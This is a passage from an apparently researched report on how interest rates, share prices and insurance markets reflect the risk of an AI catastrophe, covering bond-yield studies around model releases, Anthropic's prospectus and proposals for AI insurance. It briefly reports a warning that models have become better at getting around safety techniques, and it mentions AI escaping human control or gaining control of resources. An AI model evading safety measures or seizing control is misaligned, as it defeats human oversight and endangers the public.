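| γ | Expected growth | Deduction for uncertainty | Yearly extinction hazard | Chance of extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
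| 1 | 1.75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.75% | 0.25 points | 0.25% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.75% | 0 | 1% | 26% |
| 2 | 1.75% | 3.75 points | 2% | 45% |

The last row is less contrived than it may look, because a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the long-run growth rate would produce its deduction. Changing the assumption about impatience would produce many more combinations, even before allowing for survivable disasters, unequal gains or government deficits.

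The level of rates therefore cannot identify the probability that investors assign to an AI catastrophe, though it can be evidence that they don't hold extreme views. If most investors thought that AI had an even chance of either enriching or killing everyone within ten years, rates would be much higher unless something very large were holding them down. But an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, roughly what Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates imply, would add only about one percentage point to rates, no more than the unexplained movements of the past few years, and the effect of the LEAP experts' hazard would be too small to detect.

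Even a perfect measure would show only what investors believe, and they have no more experience of extinction than anyone else. Changes in bond prices over a few days are somewhat easier to interpret than the prices themselves, because people's impatience and the age of the population hardly change in that time.

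## How bond and share prices have moved with AI news

When an AI company releases a new model, investors learn something about how fast AI is improving. If they thought faster progress brought either abundance or extinction closer, long-term interest rates should rise around such releases. Andrews and Farboodi found that US government bond yields fell instead, mainly around the releases that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress.

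### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi collected the dates of major model releases between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025. They chose four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) whose models most often ranked near the top of a public leaderboard based on users' votes. The list has 31 models but only 30 dates, because GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day in March 2023.

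They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about twelve weeks in all, and repeated the analysis with a window half as long. The windows start before the release because news leaks. The testing organization METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

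Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. To avoid crediting one release with another's effect, Andrews and Farboodi use a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of every release whose window includes that day. The method works only if every release has roughly the same effect.

### Could it be chance?

Bond yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI, and 30 dates is a small sample. As one check, Andrews and Farboodi ran a permutation test. They replaced the real dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each calendar year the same, measured yields around those days, and repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is roughly the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases have no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

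The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within a year, but a company may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. A time-shift test allows for this by keeping the release dates fixed and shifting the whole history of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. Because this requires extra yield data after the last release, the test can use only releases up to early July 2025.

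Andrews and Farboodi also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using a Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The table shows p-values for the change in yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days either side | Time shift, 15 days either side | Time shift, 30 days either side |
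|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the faster-progress releases in the shorter window. It is weaker for all the releases together in the longer window, which produced the average fall of more than 10 basis points. The size of the forecast change also mattered only in the shorter window, where the rank correlation between changes in the forecast date and changes in ten-year inflation-linked yields was 0.61, compared with 0.22 in the longer one.

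Other events could have caused some of the falls. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before the release of GPT-4. Leaving out any single date makes little difference to the result. If certain pairs or trios of dates are left out, yields still fall, but the result is no longer statistically significant. At long maturities, the falls around the faster-progress releases remained unusual when Andrews and Farboodi compared them with yield changes on the days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and Treasury auctions.

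Yields did not rise after bad news about AI, though they should have if good news lowers them. One possible reason is that the bad news was not very bad. The forecast probability on another Metaculus question, whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster-progress releases, but it also rose by 0.5 points around the slower-progress ones. Almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95 percent since then.

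### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi infer beliefs from yields using a version of the interest-rate equation in which δ is the hazard of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a post-scarcity economy. They examine forward rates, the rates that today's bond prices imply for future loans, in this case loans starting at least ten years from now.

Greater uncertainty about long-run growth would lower the most distant forward rates the most, while a change in expected growth, or in the probability of an extreme outcome, would lower them all equally. Compared with other dates, forward real rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, by about the same amount at every horizon, so uncertainty seems to have played little part.

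If a change in expected growth explains the whole fall, investors lowered their forecasts of annual growth by 0.098/γ percentage points, or 0.049 points when γ is 2. If extreme outcomes explain it, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of those outcomes by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

These totals are hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call them surprisingly large. To fall by 2.93 points, a yearly probability must start at 2.93 percent or higher, and at 2.93 percent a year the chance of extinction or post-scarcity within 30 years is almost 60 percent. That alone would have pushed real interest rates well above the 1.6 percent that 30-year bonds paid at the end of 2022, unless something else was holding them down. A single release would also have lowered the yearly probability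 by more than the entire 0.08 percent that the LEAP experts' forecasts imply, although their figure covers only catastrophe.

The same fall in yields could mean either that investors became a little less afraid of extinction or that they became a little more afraid of a collapse that people survive. With γ at 2, a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves would also lower rates by about 0.098 points.

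The 2025 version of the paper relied more on the extinction and growth readings. According to its abstract, Andrews and Farboodi studied releases in 2023 and 2024 and interpreted the fall in yields as lower expected growth, a lower probability of extreme outcomes, or both. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, reports that the earlier sample included DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and implied a total fall of about 3 percentage points in the yearly probability of extreme outcomes. The total in the 2026 version is about the same but comes from many more releases, so the average effect per release is smaller. The new version also gives more weight to other explanations and concludes only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

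### Prices where nobody survives

One explanation can be tested without assuming a value for γ. The price of an asset is the average of its payment times the stochastic discount factor, which is zero where nobody survives. If M is the factor and two assets A and B make payments of Y on the same date, the ratio of their prices is

P(A)/P(B) = E[M × Y(A)] / E[M × Y(B)] = E[M × Y(A) | M > 0] / E[M × Y(B) | M > 0]

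The vertical bar means "given that". The probability of survival multiplies both prices, so it cancels out of their ratio, which depends only on futures with survivors. Post-scarcity futures also have no effect on the ratio if extra money is worthless in them.

Suppose that in 20 years people will either have survived or gone extinct. If they survive, a unit of consumption then is worth 0.6 units today. An inflation-linked bond pays one unit. An ordinary bond pays a fixed number of dollars, which will buy only 0.8 units because of inflation.

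| | 2% chance of extinction | 10% chance of extinction | 10% chance of extinction and lower inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of inflation-linked bond | 0.588 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Price of ordinary bond | 0.470 | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Raising the chance of extinction from 2 to 10 percent lowers both prices by 8 percent and raises both yields by about 0.4 percentage points, but doesn't change the ratio. In the last column, inflation is lower, so the ordinary bond's payout buys 0.84 units if people survive, and the ratio rises.

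Around the 30 releases, ordinary Treasury bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity. The change was marginally significant for maturities of nine years or more. A lower probability of extinction or post-scarcity therefore cannot be the only reason yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may also have started to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

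This test cannot show whether fear of extinction rose or fell, because the ratio excludes it. Comparing shares with bonds, or gold with land, would have the same problem.

### Open and closed models

Most of the models in Andrews and Farboodi's studies are closed, meaning the company keeps their internal parameters, or weights, secret. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. Björkegren compared 24 closed releases with 23 open ones from late 2022 to 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open release, using a window of 15 trading days on either side. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

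The difference between open and closed releases is a problem for any explanation in which AI progress itself lowers yields, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted by similar amounts around both. If the interest-rate equation is the right guide, closed releases made extinction or post-scarcity seem less likely, while open ones made them seem more likely.

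Investors could conceivably think that way. Some of the commentators Björkegren cites consider open models especially dangerous because users can remove the safeguards. But open models usually lag behind the best closed ones, and there are less dramatic explanations. Open models may spread the gains from AI more widely, or lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems.

The rise around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests Björkegren could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend in yields. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast date earlier and those that moved it later, whereas this difference is central to Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 results. The two studies used different samples, which may explain the disagreement. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases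 by Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the faster-progress releases, but the result was less significant.

### Safer government debt

Good news about AI might also lower yields by making the US government a safer borrower. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that future taxes back government bonds. When growth speeds up, tax revenue rises at least as fast as GDP, while most government spending rises much less.

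Using CBO's estimates, they calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. Their article puts the resulting fall in yields at 70 basis points in one passage and 101 in another. Ten-year yields fell by much less, 9 basis points, around the 17 releases in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. By this reasoning, investors need only have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.01 points per release to produce that fall. The fall, which looked like pessimism about growth, would then be a sign of mild optimism.

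If government debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found little change around the releases in the price of five-year credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, although five-year bond yields fell. The gap between company and government bond yields should also have widened around the faster-progress releases, but it did not. This second check is weaker because AI may have made some companies safer borrowers too.

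Two other explanations depend on who receives the gains. In Maresca's model, the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose out. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go to wealthy households, which save much of the money, increasing demand for safe bonds. Neither explanation involves extinction, and Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which is right.

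### Shares as insurance

Share prices responded less clearly than bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the shares of NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, mostly moved no differently around AI model releases than around random dates.

Chen models how a possible AI singularity should affect share prices. In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but also halves the share that goes to ordinary investors, so their consumption falls by a quarter. With risk aversion (γ) set at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to them. AI companies' dividends more than triple at the same time, while other companies' dividends rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when investors most need the money, which makes them valuable as insurance.

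The table shows the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk shrinks the premium on AI shares because the insurance they provide pays nothing if everyone is dead. Relative prices still reflect only futures with survivors. In Chen's model, extinction replaces some of the singularities that people would have survived, so AI booms become less common among the futures with survivors.

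The last two rows of the table compare a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 6 percent over 30 years, with no chance at all. The ratio is 1.7 in both rows and the prices differ by only about 3 percent, so an observer could learn little from this effect.

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of Chen's paper, working from Chen's specification. Chen corrected a few errors by hand and wrote a preface warning that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written and holds only if there is no extinction risk. The proposition concerns investors who cannot insure themselves against losing out from AI and may therefore want to block it even when the total gains exceed the losses.

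The model also lacks the constant ū that Jones uses to give life a positive utility. Without it, life has negative utility and extinction has zero, so extinction counts as an improvement. That would distort judgments about whether to develop AI, but it doesn't affect the share prices, which depend on the value of an extra dollar to survivors. The formula in the paper reproduces the figures for other shares in the table.

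The evidence for such a premium is thin. Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that higher earnings explain part of the difference.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 might seem a better test, because the company told buyers about the danger. US law requires companies to disclose risks to investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. One listed risk is that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

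Some people inside Anthropic share this concern, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In its prospectus, the company also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The length of these warnings is a poor measure of the danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum's, a quantum-computing company's, has 50,400. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who read Anthropic's filing closely, thinks it understates the danger. He says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it mentions existential risk only briefly.

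The passages that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote give no probability of catastrophe, and investors who disagree completely about that probability could still agree on a price. Suppose a share will be worth $250 if AI succeeds, $50 if it disappoints and nothing if humanity dies out. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that a dollar is worth the same in every future with survivors, consider two investors:

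| | Success ($250) | Disappointment ($50) | Extinction ($0) | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investor | 25% | 75% | 0% | $100 |
| Second investor | 30% | 50% | 20% | $100 |

Comparing the share with a safe bond would not reveal the second investor's fear either. A bond that pays $100 is worth $100 to the first investor and $80 to the second, so the second values the share more highly relative to the bond. An observer who saw only these relative values would correctly conclude that the second investor is more optimistic about AI in the futures that people survive, but would learn nothing about the 20 percent risk.

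News can also raise both expected profits and the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Mills reports a warning in the same document that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures. If Anthropic announced a breakthrough in self-improvement, its share price might rise even if every investor thought extinction had become more likely.

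Most of the harm from a catastrophe would not affect the share price. Someone with $1,000 of Anthropic shares and a life valued at $10 million loses an expected $10 on the shares from a 1 percent chance of extinction, but $100,000 from the risk to their own life. Selling the shares would not make them any safer. People who own no shares face the same risk. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI companies need a second prospectus to cover the risks to people other than investors.

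## Insurance for catastrophic AI losses

Liability insurance covers some of the harm that share prices leave out, because it pays people the policyholder injures, up to a limit. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so the price of cover might show how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. But in 2026, insurers offered AI companies little cover for large losses, and many sought permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies.

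### How insurers set a premium

An insurance premium has four main parts:

Premium = expected claims + running costs + cost of capital + allowance for uncertainty

If a company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 million of damage, its expected claims are $10,000 a year. The insurer charges more than this because it needs money in reserve for years when claims are far above average, and the investors who supply this capital want a return. It also adds an allowance for uncertainty in case the true probability is higher than 1 percent.

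*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable. Losses should happen by chance, and one customer's losses should be mostly independent of another's. Insurers should be able to estimate how likely and how large losses are, and the largest possible loss should be limited. Insurers and customers must both find the premium acceptable. Customers should not cause losses on purpose or take less care because they are insured (moral hazard).

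Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied a similar test, with nine criteria, in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. Generative AI did worst on the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the gap between what customers and insurers know. Insurers struggle to check how a company uses AI, and the riskiest companies have the most reason to buy cover. In a survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses, demand was highest among companies that used AI heavily or had already suffered serious failures.

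The average loss is hard to estimate because past losses vary widely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS, cites a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot that cost 812 Canadian dollars and a copyright case that Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Jia and colleagues were less worried about the lack of data on how often losses happen, because they expect enough claims in the medium term. That is plausible for faulty chatbots, but insurers cannot collect claims data on disasters that have never happened.

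### Why a shared model breaks pooling

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. The insurer keeps enough money to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, and its capital costs 10 percent a year. Leaving out running costs and uncertainty, the premium depends on whether the losses have a common cause:

| Cause of the losses | Expected claims per year | Money needed to pay claims in 199 years out of 200 | Premium per company |
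|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated accidents | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| Failures of three AI models, each used by a third of the companies | $10 million | $333 million | $42,300 |
| Failure of one AI model used by all the companies | $10 million | $1 billion | $109,000 |
| Unrelated accidents (0.9% a year) and a rare failure of one shared model (0.1% a year) | $10 million | $18 million | $10,800 |

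If accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and rarely more than 19. If every loss comes from the failure of one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Each company would then have to pay $109,000 for cover that pays out $10,000 on average, and few would buy it.

The rare failure in the last row is worse for the insurer because it barely affects the premium. The insurer's standard is to be able to pay claims in 199 years out of 200, so it holds no capital for a failure that happens once in 1,000 years. When that failure happens, the insurer can pay less than 2 percent of the claims. A premium set this way leaves out catastrophe, much as a median growth forecast does.

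*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of AI deployments depend on three model providers. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance, and his co-authors include insurers, academics and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The broker Gallagher Re has warned that a flaw in one model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). An insurer can limit its exposure to hurricanes by covering buildings in different regions, but covering customers in different regions does not limit its exposure to a flawed model if they all use that model.

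An industry expert quoted in Actuarial Review disagrees, saying that language models do not affect a thousand organizations at once, although an attacker who could suddenly carry out 100 attacks a week instead of ten might produce a similar pattern of losses. Companies also use the same model for different tasks and with different safeguards, so a single flaw is unlikely to harm them all equally. The true cost of shared failures is probably between the extremes in the table, but insurers do not know where.

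### What insurers covered and excluded in 2026

Many older business policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. In January 2026, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made available optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use to remove this cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80 percent of insurers' requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley wants to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which might let it refuse to pay merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

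Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI, but some may choose not to. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers had not checked theirs. In the Geneva Association's survey a year earlier, more than 60 percent of medium and large companies believed they already had cover for generative AI.

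Other insurers are adding cover. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a new policy for small and medium-sized businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Some specialist insurers offer cover of up to $25 million or $50 million per customer. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a proper market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. They may well be right about ordinary losses, though the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

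In May 2026, Leung and colleagues mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They sorted the threats into four groups: those that insurers explicitly cover, those that older policies may cover without mentioning them, those that insurers exclude, and those that ordinary private insurance cannot handle. The last group includes the failure of a widely used model, which they consider the only truly new problem for insurers. Only one of the 55 threats belongs to their category for losses that hit many companies at once. The map reflects what insurers say in public, and a court might read the actual policies differently.

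Another chart, which the Geneva Association adapted from work by the broker Aon, compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. Insurance against employment claims, for example, isn't meant to cover patent disputes.

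### Where liability and insurance stop

AI developers need far more insurance than most of their customers do. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, which may be less than its lawsuits could cost. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

Insurers know, at least in principle, how to handle commercial losses such as lawsuits over copyright, faulty advice and even individual deaths. They call a loss catastrophic once it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. The LEAP survey's threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, is far higher. An insurer could therefore have excellent data on losses of hundreds of millions of dollars but none on deaths at that scale.

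Liability gives a company no financial reason to care about damage beyond what it can pay. Lawyers call a company that could cause such damage judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most $100 million a year to remove the risk, a hundredth of the expected harm.

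The Trump administration now wants to use liability to enforce AI safety, which will lead to disputes over who pays, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, as reported by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. Refusing to shield the companies keeps their own money at risk, but it doesn't give them enough to pay for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

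After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, award damages or pay a claim. The expected payout for extinction is zero however likely it is, so insurance premiums, like asset prices, leave out futures in which nobody survives. A higher risk of extinction could even lower premiums if it made survivable disasters less likely.

As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay extra damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. A court using the US transportation department's value of $14.2 million per life would add $14.2 billion for the 1,000 expected deaths. Developers would then pay for extreme risks before a catastrophe that could leave no one to compensate. But the court would have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 chance with as little evidence as anyone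 else has, and it still could not collect more than the developer owns.

### Compulsory insurance

One proposal is to require AI developers to buy liability insurance. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil models this on car insurance. American insurers pay for the harm cars do to other people, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers that had to pay for AI accidents would have a similar interest in accurate safety tests.

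In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recommends requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents but not routine ones. Customers already avoid companies whose products often fail, but a catastrophic accident may harm people who never chose to deal with the company. Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive puts no outsider's money at risk, so no outsider has a financial reason to check the developer's safety.

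The amount of cover available seriously limits what insurance can do. A developer with $100 billion could already lose more than $300 million in court, so requiring it to hold $300 million of insurance would add little to the money at stake. The benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections. If those were weak, insurance could do harm, because the developer would no longer pay for the first $300 million of damage.

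Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to enforce security. The insurers may also have helped finance the criminals by paying ransoms. Trout proposes that a single specialist insurer cover the few largest developers, which would reduce such competition. That insurer would have more power to demand safety measures, but developers who disagreed with its judgment could not switch to another.

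### An industry mutual

The specialist insurer could be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to watch one another because they would help pay for each other's accidents.

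A proposal in Lawfare would create a similar incentive through the law. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier AI companies would owe the rest. State insurance guaranty associations already work on this principle. When an insurer fails, the surviving insurers help pay its customers.

Members could probably raise far more than the insurance market offers now. A fund of $13 billion would cost five developers $2.6 billion each, and the total is less than 2 percent of what the largest technology companies plan to invest this year. Trout and colleagues expect most of the money to come from the members, with ordinary insurers contributing some capital and expertise.

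The main objection to a mutual is that five companies are too few to spread a large risk well. They also use similar technology, and after an AI disaster investors would probably sell shares in all of them just as the mutual asked them for money. Competition between members is a further problem, because they might resist sharing information about accidents, or agree on standards that suit them and keep out new rivals.

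### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also turn to investors to cover catastrophic losses. In AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors interest each year. If a specified disaster happens, the entity uses some or all of the money to compensate victims, and the investors lose that amount.

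Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2 percent of their money a year on average. They would also want a reward of four to six times the expected loss for bearing such an unfamiliar risk:

Yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The 2 percent is an assumption. Growth may be slower, judging by cyber insurance, where catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cover.

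Each developer's payments would depend on an independent safety rating, so a safer company would pay less. The bond contract would also have to define what counts as a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Payment could come sooner if it were triggered by a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of a certain amount of resources, but that event might not match the actual harm. Reti and Weil suggest putting the money in escrow after the event and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

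Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, so investors who bought bonds covering one could lose money on those bonds and their AI shares at the same time. Investors also know much less about the danger than the developers do. Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but investors might refuse to buy them simply because they could not understand the contract.

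### A federal backstop

Bonds and mutual insurers might raise billions of dollars, while the worst survivable disasters could cost trillions. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused more than $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. They argue that governments are already society's insurers of last resort and would do better to set the terms of that insurance before a disaster.

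Trout and colleagues take as their model the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power plants on their own. Insurers now pay for about the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The owners of all US reactors then share up to about $13 billion more, whichever plant caused it. The law caps what the industry owes and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims beyond that. It does not guarantee unlimited payment, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering the rest.

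After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) explains that insurers must offer terrorism cover and pay claims up to a deductible, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. The government may later recover some of the money through a surcharge on commercial premiums.

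A backstop could keep insurers from withdrawing in the same way after an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues think a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped covering AI. Growth forecasters could include this kind of catastrophe most easily, because it would lower GDP without destroying the economy.

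The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard, because companies take less care when taxpayers will bear the worst losses. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made companies less careful. They prefer the nuclear model, in which the industry pays much more before the government does. CSIS suggests preparing a backstop but introducing it in stages, and argues that it would cost nothing if it never had to pay. That argument overlooks that the promise to pay could encourage developers to take risks even in years without a disaster.

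Defining an AI catastrophe would also be harder than defining a nuclear accident. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. AI models run inside millions of business processes, so the government would need a rule for deciding which losses came from the same failure. The drug company Merck and its insurers went to court over whether the insurers could treat the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as an act of war, and they did not settle the case, worth about $1.4 billion, until January 2024.

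### Whether insurance made nuclear power safer

Supporters of AI insurance often cite nuclear power as evidence that insurers can improve safety. Trout and colleagues give much of the credit to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, which they say was critical to effective self-regulation. They also report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government modest net revenue.

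The mutual is weaker evidence for liability insurance than it seems, because it covers damage to its members' own plants and the cost of lost electricity, which owners already have strong reasons to avoid. Separate Price-Anderson insurance covers injuries to the public. The federal regulator also licenses and inspects every commercial reactor, and the industry set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so nobody can say how much insurance contributed to reactor safety.

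Sharing the cost of accidents probably gave reactor owners a reason to watch one another. A $13 billion cost split among a hundred reactors comes to about $130 million each, so an accident at one plant could be expensive for every owner. In an AI mutual with five members, each member would have a much larger stake.

It is easier to see how the industry benefits from a cap on its liability. According to Carpenter and colleagues, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses in one simulation. The $13.5 billion from insurers and reactor owners would cover less than 6 percent of that. No accident has yet exceeded the private cover, so the government's net revenue does not show that the industry pays fully for its risks. An insurer that charged too little to cover houses against a once-in-500-years earthquake could also make a profit for decades.

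The nuclear industry's record is good evidence that a liability cap can make a dangerous industry insurable, but only modest evidence that insurers make it safer. The nuclear industry also has a strong regulator. An AI insurance scheme that adopted the cap without comparable inspections would omit what may have been the more important part of the nuclear system.

### Estimating losses from imagined disasters

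Governments could ask insurers to estimate their losses from an AI catastrophe without asking them to cover it. Each year, the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. In the 2024 scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI.

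Insurers receive detailed instructions, which in 2026 included the coordinates of the crash and the time the cloud service would take to recover. They estimate their total losses, then how much they, other insurers and the government would pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. A contractor combines the answers so that the Treasury does not see individual companies' figures. Running the whole terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

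Estimating the damage from an attack does not establish how likely the attack is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the theory behind the proposal, goes further than the Treasury does. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance experts would estimate their probability and cost. Repeating the process would gradually turn disasters nobody had imagined into ones people had imagined but not yet seen. Keeping the groups separate should reduce the risk that a scenario is judged more probable because it is vivid.

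Insurers are well qualified to estimate the cost of a ruined port or a week without cloud computing, whether or not AI caused it, but they have no special knowledge of how likely an AI is to escape human control. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global, with one failure setting off others, and that an exercise for AI might have to be much larger than the one for terrorism.

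The Treasury asks insurers about their own losses, and an insurer that excludes AI from its coverage could truthfully report none. As these exclusions spread, the estimates would fall even if the danger stayed the same. An exercise for AI would therefore need to cover total damage.

### What a premium can tell a forecaster

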